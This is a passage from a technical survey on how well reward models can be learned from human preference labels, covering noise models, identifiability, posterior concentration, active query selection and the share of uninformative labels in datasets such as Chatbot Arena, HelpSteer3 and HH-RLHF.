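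The Fisher information gives a local view of the problem. For one pair with a known default, the information about Δ and β together is the matrix

p(1 − p) · [β², βΔ; βΔ, Δ²]

With Δ = 2 and β = 0.5, the matrix is 0.197 · [0.25, 1; 1, 4]. The second row is four times the first, so the matrix has rank one, and the labels measure only one combination of the two unknowns, the product βΔ. Raising Δ by 1% and lowering β by 1% leaves this product almost unchanged. A thousand labels make every entry a thousand times larger, but the rank is still one. The rank also stays at one if the default is also unknown.

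These results allow attention and defaults to differ freely from pair to pair. If β were the same for every pair, and the only default were a habit of choosing one side that randomising the order cancels out, the labels would again determine the ratios of small gaps. How much these results matter for a real dataset therefore depends on how much attention varies between its pairs.

### Noisy and noiseless comparisons

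Two reinforcement learning papers examine a related question for the case where people compare sequences of actions and each sequence is worth the sum of its rewards.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives an example in which noiseless labels aren't enough to determine the best decision. An agent can take a safe option worth 0, or a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. With a prize of 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average, and with a prize of 9 it is worth −0.5. A noiseless annotator prefers winning to the safe option and the safe option to losing in both cases, so the labels are the same, even though the agent should gamble only when the prize is 11.

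In principle, Bradley–Terry noise would let the labels distinguish a prize of 11 from a prize of 9. In practice, the difference would be hard to detect, because annotators would prefer the safe option only about 2 times in 100,000 if the prize is 11 and 12 times in 100,000 if it is 9.

Noise in the labels doesn't help identify a constant added to every step's reward. An agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal should hurry there, while one that gains 1 point per step should stay away. Yet people who compare sequences of equal length by their total reward give the same labels in both cases, with or without noise.

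*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* shows that labels can reveal more about the reward when sequences can be any length. Comparing a single step with an empty sequence, which is worth 0, reveals the reward of that step, including its additive constant. This relies on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited labels for every pair. The paper also shows that noiseless choices can reveal the relative sizes of gaps if people compare gambles instead of guaranteed outcomes.

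| What people compare | With noise of a known form | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward, sequences of equal length | Sizes of the gaps, but not a constant per step | Order |
| Total reward, sequences of any length | The reward of every possible step | Order, and in some environments little more |
| Regret | The best behaviour | The best behaviour |

Regret, in the last row, measures how far a sequence falls short of the best possible decisions. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves that labels based on regret identify the best behaviour with or without noise. This assumes that annotators can recognise the best decisions, which is doubtful for tasks they don't understand well.

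An ordinary reward model scores each response once, so the missing constant does no harm. It would matter if a developer added up rewards over a conversation whose length the chatbot can influence, because a constant bonus for every turn would favour longer conversations.

### Ties, margins and anchors

A developer can recover the scale of the rewards by comparing them with something of known size, such as a tie threshold. In the Rao–Kupper model with reward gap Δ, tie threshold α and noise s, the log-odds of the first response winning outright are (Δ − α)/s and those of the second are (−Δ − α)/s, which sum to −2α/s. Suppose the first response wins 48% of the time, the second wins 11% and the rest are ties. The threshold is then about 1.1 times the noise. Ties alone determine only this ratio, so the developer has to know the threshold independently. If α is 1.1 in units of reward, both the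 noise and the gap are 1, and if α is 2.2, both are 2.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a more general result for *margins*, known amounts that the model subtracts from the gap. Each comparison e has a score

tₑ = (Δₑ − mₑ)/q

where mₑ is the margin and q is a noise level that all comparisons for one prompt share. The scores determine q and every gap unless one can assign a number to each response so that every margin equals the difference between two of those numbers. In that case the margins behave just like rewards, and the scale stays free.

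Suppose A's reward is 2 higher than B's, B's is 2 higher than C's, and q is 2. Each pair's score is its reward gap minus its margin, divided by q. With a margin of 1 for all three pairs, the scores are 0.5 for A–B, 0.5 for B–C and 1.5 for A–C. Adding the first two scores and subtracting the third cancels the gaps and leaves −1/q. The result is −0.5, so q must be 2. If the margin for A–C is 2 instead, its score is 1 and the same calculation gives zero for any q. Gaps of 1.5, 1.5 and 3 with q = 1 then give the same scores.

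Real datasets hardly ever meet this condition. Leaving aside responses paired with themselves, Khorasani and colleagues found that it held for none of the 6,765 prompts in their HelpSteer2 training data and for 12 of 22,756 in HelpSteer3, mainly because most prompts have only one pair of responses. The theorem also takes the scores as given, but annotators provide only labels, so they trained a network to predict noise from features of the prompt. Their best method won 65–68% of comparisons with DPO on HelpSteer3, as judged by a reward model, but this doesn't show that the noise predictions are accurate. They prove that, without a correction for length, variation in response length alone can distort these predictions.

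The other solution, the two fixed thresholds of *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, relies on judgments of single responses. The paper assumes that these follow a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. One threshold fixes the overall level of the rewards, but stretching all rewards away from it and increasing the noise by the same factor would still change nothing. Two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, are enough:

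s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

Here z₁ and z₂ are the shares of judgments above each threshold, converted to standard normal units. If 93.3% of judgments place a response above 0 and 69.1% place it above 2, then z₁ is 1.5 and z₂ is 0.5, so s is 2 and r is 3.

This requires a normal distribution and thresholds that mean the same thing for every response. In the paper's experiments, the scores came from existing reward models or language-model judges, and the researchers set the thresholds at fixed percentiles of those scores. The resulting scale is therefore the scorer's, which may not match people's. Human anchors could also resolve the four-response example, because careful judgments of B and C against the same standards would show which group is ahead.

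### Is the order enough?

As Sun and colleagues argued, the order of the rewards is enough for picking the best of several responses. A developer who averages rewards or weighs them against a penalty needs more than their order.

Kaufmann and colleagues illustrate the point about averages with a choice between a mediocre but safe action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. The table shows a simpler case, with two sets of rewards for a bad, an adequate and an excellent response. The last column lists how often the model gives each response after the idealised reinforcement learning step with β = 1, if the reference model gives each one a third of the time.

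| Rewards | Average if always adequate | Average if half bad, half excellent | Mix after training (bad / adequate / excellent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 4% / 11% / 84% |
| 0, 2, 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 4% / 26% / 71% |

Both rows have the same order, but the better policy differs, and no value of β would turn one mix into the other.

Binary labels determine only the reward gap between two responses divided by the annotators' noise on that prompt. Adjusting β can correct the overall scale, but not noise that varies between prompts. Suppose two prompts each have a true gap of 2, but annotators are twice as noisy on the second. The fitted gaps are then 2 and 1, so with β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the better response by 7.4 for the first prompt and by 2.7 for the second. The smaller increase makes sense if the noise reflects real doubt about which response is better, but not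 if the second prompt's answers are just harder to read.

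## How uncertainty about reward shrinks, or fails to

*Posterior concentration* is the narrowing of the posterior around one reward as labels accumulate. Its speed depends on total information, the Fisher information summed over all the labels. The number of labels alone is a poor guide to that speed, because some labels may carry no information.

Suppose a developer starts with a normal prior for a reward gap, centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the two responses are nearly tied, the posterior standard deviation after n labels is approximately

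1 / √(1 + n · I)

where I is the information in one label and the 1 is the prior's contribution. A careful label near a tie carries 0.25 units, so 100 labels reduce the standard deviation to 0.20. If half of the annotators' clicks are random (ε = 0.5) and the developer knows this, a label carries only 0.0625 units and 100 labels reduce it to 0.37.

| Labels | No random clicks | ε = 0.5, known | All clicks random |
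|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

In the last column the link is flat, so every label leaves the posterior equal to the prior. A developer with 100 careful labels and 10,000 random ones, who knows which are which, learns no more about the reward than a developer with only the 100 careful labels.

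### The usual rate and its conditions

By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate as labels accumulate and the prior stops mattering. Its standard deviation is then one over the square root of the total information, and a range that holds 95% of the posterior also contains the true gap in about 95% of repeated experiments.

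Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, and Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, give the conditions. For repeated labels on one pair, the conditions are that the labels are independent and follow the assumed link, the log-likelihood is smooth, different gaps give different choice probabilities, each label carries some information, and the prior is continuous and positive around the true gap. A completely flat link violates two of these, because all gaps give the same choice probability and each label carries zero information.

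*Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) drops the smoothness condition for models in which the log-likelihood and the log prior density are both concave, such as the Bradley–Terry model with a normal prior. The random-click formula isn't log-concave, because its log-probability levels off at log(ε/2) for very negative gaps, where a concave curve would keep falling. But the formula is smooth, so the classical theorem covers it as long as ε is below 1 and the developer knows its value.

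The theorem describes a limit, and 100 labels can be far from that limit. If the true gap is 4, about 98 of 100 careful labels favour the better response. The maximum likelihood estimate is then 3.9, but with the same prior as before the posterior peaks at 3.0, because the labels carry too little information to outweigh the prior.

Random clicks therefore slow learning but don't stop it, provided their rate is known. When half the clicks are random (ε = 0.5), reaching a given precision takes 4 times as many labels as it would with no random clicks if the two rewards are nearly tied, 4.8 times as many if they differ by 1, and about 43 times as many if they differ by 4.

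### An unknown random-click rate stops the narrowing

Now suppose the true gap is 1, half of the clicks are random, and the developer doesn't know how many are. The better response wins 61.6% of the time. With unlimited labels the developer learns this share exactly, but many combinations of gap and random-click rate produce it:

| Random-click rate | Reward gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 |
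| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 2.04 |
| 0.75 | 3.23 |

The posterior concentrates on the curve through these points, and more labels on the same pair don't move it along the curve. Only the prior determines which parts of the curve are more probable. If the developer initially considers all values of ε equally likely and keeps the normal prior for the gap, the gap's posterior has a mean of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.45. The mean is close to the truth only by luck. If the gap's prior is widened to a standard deviation of 3, the same unlimited labels give a posterior mean of 2.2 and a standard deviation of 1.6.

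Economists call this situation *partial identification*. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, derived what the posterior looks like in large samples. Their result requires that the data depend on the other unknowns only through a finite set of identifiable quantities. Here the only such quantity is the share of labels favouring the first response. The posterior for the share narrows as usual, but the posterior for the gap given the share stays equal to its prior given the share. According to *On Bayesian Oracle Properties* (2015), such a posterior typically has width of order 1, whereas the usual width shrinks like 1/√n.

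*On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (Jiang, 2016) extends the result to cases where the parameters don't separate so neatly. One of its simpler examples is rounding. If someone drops the decimals when recording each measurement, the true average lies somewhere between the recorded average and one unit above it. More measurements determine the recorded average more precisely, but they don't determine where in that interval the true average lies.

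An ordinary 95% range can be misleading here. With the narrower prior, it runs from about 0.48 to 2.15, but the labels are compatible with every gap above 0.47, so the upper end comes entirely from the prior. Reporting the whole set of compatible gaps may be more honest. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) gives conditions under which the posterior for such a set concentrates on the true set, even though the posterior for a single value inside it does not.

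Other evidence can make the posterior narrow again. Jiang notes that combining studies means intersecting the regions that each one allows. Suppose the same annotators also label a pair with an obvious winner 400 times, and the winner gets 75% of the labels. The estimate of ε is then 0.5, with a standard error of 0.04. With unlimited labels on the original pair, the uncertainty about that pair's gap falls to about 0.10. To reduce it further, the developer would need more labels on the obvious pair.

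### Ignoring random clicks produces confident errors

Most developers fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and so implicitly assume that ε is zero. In the same example, the posterior then narrows around a gap of 0.47, less than half the true value. After 100 labels, its 95% range is typically about 0.06 to 0.85, which already excludes the true gap. After 10,000 labels, it is 0.43 to 0.51.

| True gap 1, half of the clicks random | ε known | ε unknown | ε ignored |
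|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation after 1,000 labels | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Standard deviation after 10,000 labels | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Gap with unlimited labels | 1.00 | anything above 0.47 | 0.47 |

Judged by the standard deviation alone, the developer who ignores the problem seems to be doing best.

Kleijn and van der Vaart cover the general case, in which the model may be unable to reproduce the data. They prove that the posterior still approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, and that it shrinks to the parameter value whose predictions are closest to the true probabilities in Kullback–Leibler divergence. This closest value must exist and be unique, the divergence must curve upwards in every direction around it, the log-likelihood must be smooth nearby, and the prior must be continuous and positive there. The theorem also requires the posterior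 to concentrate at the 1/√n rate, which they derive from the existence of tests that can distinguish the closest value from others. An earlier paper, *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006), shows that posteriors also concentrate near the closest available distribution in models with infinitely many parameters.

With a single pair, the closest prediction matches the observed share exactly. A gap of 0.47 with no random clicks predicts 61.6%, so no test on these labels could reveal the mistake.

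With several pairs, the model may fit badly, and collecting more labels may still make the developer more confident of a wrong order. In Xing's example of three responses with uneven attention, the fitted model ranks B above A although A is better and wins most of their direct comparisons. If the labels match their expected shares and the prior is flat, the posterior probability that B is better than A is 76% after 100 labels per pair and 99% after 1,000.

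A misspecified posterior can also have the wrong width. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a model that assumes measurements have a standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation is 3, the model's 95% range contains the true mean only 49% of the time. In Xing's example, the posterior's width is within a few percent of correct, but its location is wrong. For preference labels, duplicates are a more likely cause of a wrong width. If a developer counts 20 identical verdicts from a deterministic judge as 20 independent labels, the resulting posterior is about 4.5 times too narrow.

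### How many labels any method needs

Some limits apply to any analysis of the labels, not only the Bayesian one used so far. Xing derives two of them for inattentive annotators, whose choice probability is σ(βΔ), where β is attention.

One limit is the general form of the bound given earlier for finding the sign of a small gap. Suppose the gap is either δ or −δ, and a test must get the sign right with an error rate of at most α in both cases. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the labels that these two gaps produce is βδ · tanh(βδ/2) per label. It adds up over independent labels, and a reliable test is possible only if the total is large enough. This gives

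n ≥ 2(1 − 2α)² / [βδ · tanh(βδ/2)] ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

For a gap of 1 and an error rate of 5%, the minimum is 4 labels with full attention and 325 with β = 0.1. If β is zero, no number of labels is enough. So a developer who can't rule out very low attention can't promise that any fixed number of labels will be enough to find the right sign. The same argument applies to random clicks. With ε = 0.5, the minimum for a gap of 1 rises from 4 labels to 15.

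The other limit concerns whole reward functions. Suppose one of M candidates is true, all equally likely beforehand. Let dₜ be the most that any two candidates can differ in their predictions for label t, again measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

probability of choosing the wrong candidate ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ + log 2) / log M

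With 1,024 candidates, the dₜ must add up to at least 5.9 to reach an error rate of 5%, and a random click adds nothing to that sum. If every candidate predicts a gap of either 1 or −1 for any pair, each dₜ is 0.46 with full attention, so at least 13 labels are needed. With β = 0.1, each dₜ is 0.005, so at least about 1,180 labels are needed.

The Fano bound is loose. When annotators pay full attention, a label can carry at most 0.16 bits about which of the two gaps is right, and a version of the bound that uses this figure requires at least 54 labels. But both versions hold even if the developer chooses each pair based on all the earlier answers. Choosing pairs well can bring the developer closer to the limit, but it can't make up for annotators who pay no attention.

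### Choosing the next question

Choosing pairs to suit what the developer has learned so far is called active learning. *Volume removal*, a popular rule in robotics, looks for the question whose answer should rule out the most candidate rewards. If averaging over the candidates predicts shares of P₁ and P₂ for the two answers, the rule picks the question with the highest value of

1 − P₁² − P₂²

The maximum is 0.5, at an even split. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Asking Easy Questions* that comparing an option with itself always reaches this maximum, although the answer provides no information. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best question tends to get stuck on a different, more useful one. Even that question may be too hard to answer. For example, a robot learning how fast to move might ask its user to choose between 4.9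 and 5.1 metres per second.

They instead use information gain, the mutual information between the answer and the reward. The table compares the two rules for Bradley–Terry annotators.

| What the candidate rewards imply | Volume removal score | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| An option compared with itself | 0.50 | 0 |
| Half imply a gap of 0.2, half −0.2 | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| Half imply a gap of 4, half −4 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
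| All imply a gap of 4 | 0.04 | 0 |

Volume removal can't distinguish the first three questions. Information gain strongly favours the third, where the developer doesn't know the answer but the annotator does.

Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules with 15 people on two simulated tasks, driving and tossing objects into baskets, and with 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) again found, with simulated users, that learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal.

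Letting people answer "about equal" also helped. With this option, comparing something with itself no longer maximises the volume removal score, and simulated users gave fewer wrong answers. Bıyık and colleagues' formula for these answers is the Rao–Kupper model with a different symbol for the threshold.

Their method also assigns each question a penalty, and the robot stops asking when no remaining question would provide enough information to outweigh its penalty. If most answers were random and the robot knew it, this rule would correctly end the questioning early.

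Easy questions are preferable while uncertainty about reward is large, because their answers settle which of two very different possibilities is right. Once that uncertainty is gone, close pairs become worth asking about. This is consistent with the earlier result that near ties carry the most Fisher information, because Fisher information measures how well a label can refine the size of a gap whose approximate value is already known.

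*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) focuses on such pairs. Zhao and Jun want to predict the preferred response correctly for every pair in a dataset, so they check whether the confidence interval for each gap includes zero. If one gap lies between 0.5 and 3.5 and another between −0.1 and 0.3, common methods such as G-optimal design try to narrow the first interval because it is wider. Zhao and Jun try to narrow the second, because the sign of the first gap is already settled. They divide the uncertainty about each gap by the gap's absolute size and choose labels that reduce the largest of these ratios. The labels may come from other pairs that share features with the difficult one. On real and synthetic preference data, their methods needed fewer labels than existing methods.

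Their guarantee assumes that no reward gap is exactly zero and that the labels follow the assumed link. If annotators are indifferent or can't see the difference between the two responses in a pair, their labels split evenly, however many the developer buys. After 10,000 labels, the 95% interval for the gap still extends about 0.04 on each side of its centre and usually includes zero. A method that prioritizes pairs where the sign of the gap is still uncertain could spend much of its budget on such pairs.

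Choosing questions by information gain has a similar weakness if the model of the annotator is wrong. Suppose annotators skim pairs of long responses, so that 90% of their labels on these pairs are random. A question that would give 0.87 bits with careful readers gives 0.007, no more than the question about a gap of 0.2 or −0.2. A developer who assumes careful reading would still choose that question first. If the true gap is 4, the developer would gradually become confident that the gap is 0.19.

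### Active learning with imperfect annotators

Researchers often test active learning on simulated answers. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) uses two kinds of simulated teacher. One follows the Bradley–Terry model and errs mainly on close pairs. The other gives the wrong answer 10% or 15% of the time, on easy and hard pairs alike, which is equivalent to an otherwise perfect annotator who clicks at random 20% or 30% of the time. A method that works with the first kind of teacher may still fail with the second.

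*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) introduces PreferenceEKF, an approximately Bayesian method for neural reward models. The paper's main experiments use simulated annotators who always prefer the sequence of actions with the higher total reward. With labels from real crowdworkers, however, none of the methods tested learned better from actively chosen pairs than from random ones.

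Uninformative labels may not have caused this result. The crowdworkers may have disagreed with one another, and PreferenceEKF assumes a single annotator. Even with perfect simulated labels, active selection did much worse than random selection on a couple of the 12 tasks in one set of tests. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that savings measured on simulated answers will carry over to people.

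One response is to model the annotators as well as the questions. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, estimate each person's reliability during training and ask for feedback where the learning agent is most uncertain. Focusing on uncertain cases made learning faster in most of their tests, including simple games and a simulated blood-glucose task, though they call these results preliminary. Estimating reliability can also reveal the approximate rate of random clicking, which must be known at least roughly for the posterior to keep narrowing.

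Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, try to make the answers more informative. Their robot identifies which task features the user's earlier teaching covered poorly, asks about those, and explains what to look at. In simulation, choosing questions this way beat standard active learning by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. In a user study, the targeted questions and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and combining them worked best. In Xing's terms, the explanations probably raise β. That makes them more promising than better question selection alone when annotators miss real differences, though they could also steer people towards whatever the robot mentions.

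### Large neural reward models

These limits also hold for reward models with billions of parameters, because a larger network can't extract information that the labels don't contain. The formulas for the width of the posterior are harder to apply to such models. They assume a fixed number of parameters, a single best value and positive information in every direction, whereas many settings of a large network's weights produce the same rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that nobody has fully studied how accurate the usual local approximations are for deep reward models.

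When no setting of the model is exactly right, the posterior may not settle on the best one. Bochkina describes simulations in which it approached a mixture of several settings instead. This can happen when mixing the predictions of two settings gives a prediction that no single setting can make, which may well be true of neural reward models.

Computing the exact posterior of a large network is impractical, so developers often train an *ensemble*, several reward models that differ in their random starting points or training samples, and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Disagreement can reveal that the data contain little information about some kind of response, but it is much less likely to reveal a mistake that all the members share. Suppose each member fits a Bradley–Terry model to its own random resample of 1,000 labels from the example with a true gap of 1 and ε = 0.5. Their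 estimates will cluster around 0.47 with a spread of about 0.065. No member accounts for random clicks, so the ensemble's estimates, like the posterior that ignores ε, are tightly concentrated around the wrong value. If all the members train on the same single label per pair until they fit it, they may also agree on which response is better when that label was random.

Some reward models also predict a variance for each response, which is different from posterior uncertainty. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, the variance describes how much judgments of a response differ, so it should stay large for a controversial response however many labels there are. The paper proves that its estimates of the average reward and the variance both converge, but only if the number of anchor judgments grows along with the number of comparisons.

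## How much real preference data is close to uninformative

No preference dataset comes with a figure for the share of its labels that carry little or no information about reward. Measuring this would require knowing how strongly each label depends on the reward gap, which can't be determined from one label per pair. Researchers have instead measured stand-ins, such as how often people declare ties, how often a reward model's predictions differ from the labels, or how many labels a data-cleaning program flags. The results range from about 1% to 48%, and two methods can give very different figures for the same dataset.

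### Votes without a winner

Xing analysed 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, of which 31% were ties. This figure probably includes votes for "both are bad", which Arena users could choose instead of "tie". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) counted the two separately in about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, and 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". In a smaller sample of 7,738 Arena votes from *DIAL* (2026), a paper on language-model judges, 11% were ties and 19% were "both are bad".

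A "both are bad" vote means that neither response met the user's standard. If two responses have rewards of 1 and 4 and the user accepts nothing below 5, the user rejects both, even though their rewards differ by 3. The vote is evidence about the level of the rewards but says very little about the gap between them. A developer who counts it as half a win for each side pushes the estimated gap towards zero with little evidence that the gap is small.

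Users' standards also rise over time. Chen and colleagues tracked votes on pairs of chatbots whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, while the share of votes for a winner fell and the share of ties stayed level. Two datasets about the same chatbots, collected six months apart, could therefore differ by about 10 percentage points in the share of votes with no winner.

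How much of the data is close to uninformative also depends on which chatbots are compared. According to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site deliberately collected more votes on chatbots of similar strength, because their order was the most uncertain. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) studied pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes. The median tie rate was 11% across all these pairs, but 21% where the better chatbot won no more than 60% of the decisive votes. This relationship is stronger than the one Tang and colleagues found for individual votes, possibly because averaging over hundreds of votes removes most of the variation between prompts.

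Other datasets without the "both are bad" button have similar tie rates. According to the counts in *DIAL*, ties make up 30% of the human labels in MT-Bench and 11% in PandaLM, a benchmark of answers to instructions.

None of these figures is the share of uninformative labels in a training set. Developers often discard ties, and the uninformative labels that remain are from people who picked a winner without a real preference. A tie button should reduce their number, but the votes don't show by how much.

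Lee also counted close contests directly, by how often the winner's share of decisive votes was 60% or less, which corresponds to a reward gap of at most 0.41:

| Dataset | What is compared | Close contests |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Pairs of chatbots, at least 200 votes each | 17.6% |
| Pick-a-Pic (images) | Pairs of image models on one prompt, at least 10 votes each | 14.2% |
| BigCodeArena (code) | Pairs of chatbots, at least 10 votes each | 41% |

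Two chatbots can split their votes evenly even when every prompt has a clear winner, for example if one is much better at code and the other at prose. The Pick-a-Pic figure avoids this problem because it covers one prompt at a time, but ten votes per pair is a small sample. After ten votes, a pair with a true choice probability of 50% has a 34% chance of showing a split more uneven than 60–40, and a pair with a true probability of 75% has a 22% chance of showing a split of 60–40 or closer.

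### Weak preferences in HelpSteer3-Preference

How often annotators use grades such as "slightly better" depends on who the annotators are, although these grades seem to offer a more direct measure. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, three parts of the dataset (general questions, science and code) have few pairs near the middle of the scale and peaks around "better" in each direction. The multilingual part has a single peak near zero, as does the earlier HelpSteer2-Preference. One company supplied the annotators for the first three parts, and another supplied those for the multilingual part. The paper suggests that the first company may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier, so the responses differed less. We can't tell from the grades which explanation is right.

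The processing of the labels makes the dataset look more certain than its annotators were. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. The developers then:

- removed pairs that anyone had marked as having no valid response,
- kept the three scores that agreed most,
- removed pairs where even those three differed by more than 2,
- averaged the three scores and rounded to a whole number.

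A zero in the released data can therefore only come from three "slightly better" scores that don't all favor the same response, such as −1, 1 and 1, rather than from an annotator declaring a tie. Any other mix of directions includes two scores at least 3 apart. The developers left the zeros out of reward model training, so the three retained annotators agree about which response is better in every pair used for training.

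That agreement can be an artefact. Suppose five annotators can't tell two responses apart, and each flips a coin to decide which one to call "slightly better". At least three coins must land the same way, and the procedure keeps three matching scores. The pair then enters the training data as a unanimous slight preference, even though nobody had a preference. With three annotators, the same thing happens a quarter of the time.

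The dataset's reported agreement (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect) and the share of zeros both describe the labels after this filtering. Based on counts from Khorasani and colleagues, zeros make up 5.6% of the 38,459 training pairs in HelpSteer3 and 22% of the 8,677 in HelpSteer2. The filter removed the pairs with the most disagreement and turned some coin flips into clear labels, so neither the agreement nor the share of zeros is an estimate for the raw data.

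Developers may also discard weak preferences before training. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta left out the two weakest of its four grades of preference strength when training both the reward model and DPO. Even a reliable estimate of how many annotator labels are close to uninformative would therefore not apply to the data developers train on.

### How often predictions match the labels

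If a label is a coin flip, no reward model can predict it better than chance, so low accuracy may indicate uninformative labels. In Meta's 2023 work on Llama 2, for example, the helpfulness reward model picked the preferred response in 80.7% of the pairs that annotators had graded "significantly better", 67.5% of "better", 60.9% of "slightly better" and 54.7% of "negligibly better / unsure".

The labels may be better than chance even though the last figure is close to it. If annotators chose the better response in 73% of pairs, the reward model chose it in 60%, and their errors were independent, the two would also agree about 55% of the time. Annotators could give this grade because they thought the responses were about equally good or because they couldn't tell which was better, and in the second case one response could be much better than the other.

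We can't work out how common the weakest grade was from the published accuracies, either. Meta's safety reward model scored 94.3%, 76.3%, 65.7% and 55.3% on the four grades, from strongest to weakest, and 64.5% overall. Those numbers are consistent with anywhere from 12% to 76% of the safety pairs having the weakest grade.

Accuracy does give an upper limit on the share of coin flips. A coin flip matches a prediction made without seeing it half the time. If predictions match a share A of the labels, then at most

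2(1 − A)

of the labels can be coin flips, since even perfect predictions of all the others couldn't make up for more. The Llama 2 helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time overall, so at most 74% of those labels were coin flips. The lower limit is zero, because the model could have made all the errors that random clicking would explain.

The same reasoning works with a second person in place of the model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, and about 73% among OpenAI's training labelers. The corresponding upper limits are 74% for Anthropic and 55% for OpenAI.

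*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), an audit of public datasets, compared preference labels with the scores of an independent reward model. The two agreed on only 70–80% of pairs in UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, TuluDPO and ORPO. In HelpSteer, most of the predicted reward gaps between paired responses were close to zero. The audit treats the mismatches as possible labelling problems. Because a random label would disagree with the reward model half the time, the 20–30% mismatch rate means that at most 40–60% of the labels could be random.

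But we would also expect agreement of 70–80% from annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model and never click at random. If reward gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.7, such annotators choose the better response 75% of the time. Even a reward model that assigned every response its true reward would then disagree with a quarter of the labels.

### Ten reward models trained on HH-RLHF

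The most detailed study of a single dataset is still by Wang and colleagues, who examined HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They trained ten reward models on the same labels in different orders. For each pair, they averaged the ten predicted reward gaps, counting a gap as positive if the model scored the recorded winner higher.

For about 25% of the training pairs, the average gap was negative, so the models scored the rejected response higher on average, even though they had trained on the annotator's label. Many other averages were close to zero. When one user asked for help setting up an outdoor running routine, both responses asked what kind of running or programme the user had in mind, and the average gap was 0.003. In another pair, a refusal to give out a singer's home address scored an average of 9.16 higher than a response that supplied one.

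The researchers then sorted the pairs by average gap, split them into ten equal bands and trained a new reward model on each band alone:

- Models trained on the lowest 20% did worse than chance on the validation labels. Reversing the labels in these two bands made the resulting models much better.
- Models trained on the band from 20% to 40% scored about 0.5, no better than guessing.
- Models trained on the remaining bands did clearly better than chance, but the top 10% did not produce the best model.

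On the top band, the training loss quickly fell towards zero while the validation loss rose, which suggests the model was learning superficial patterns. Softening the labels so that they no longer counted as certain improved the result.

As a check, the researchers had GPT-4 label validation pairs and compared its labels with the original ones in groups of 500. Agreement was 16% in the group with the lowest average gap, 54% where the gap was near zero, and 96% in the group with the highest. The 54% is only about two standard errors above chance.

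Wang and colleagues call the lowest band incorrect and the next one ambiguous. "Incorrect" is too strong. Sorting by the gap in favour of the recorded winner puts at the bottom all the pairs in which the worse response won, including those where a careful annotator happened to choose a slightly worse response. A model trained only on these pairs will do worse than chance, and reversing their labels will help, whether or not anyone made a mistake.

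Two very different datasets would both have 25% of labels against the better response. In the first, nobody clicks at random and the reward gaps have a standard deviation of 1.7, so about 9% of pairs have a choice probability between 45% and 55%. In the second, half of all labels are random clicks and the rest always favour the better response. The reported 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers fits the first dataset somewhat better, because two annotators would agree about 67% of the time there, while a researcher who never erred would match crowdworkers 75% of the time in the second. However, differences in taste could lower agreement in either dataset, and 25% may itself be too low because the ten models had already partly fitted the labels they were used to judge.

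The middle band is better evidence of uninformative labels, since GPT-4 also found little difference in quality between the responses in similar pairs. But the sorting also limits how much the labels in this band can agree with the models' ranking, because pairs land here when the models' gap is near zero, whichever way the label points. And if these pairs really are near ties, their labels still help in learning that the gaps are small, which accuracy doesn't measure.

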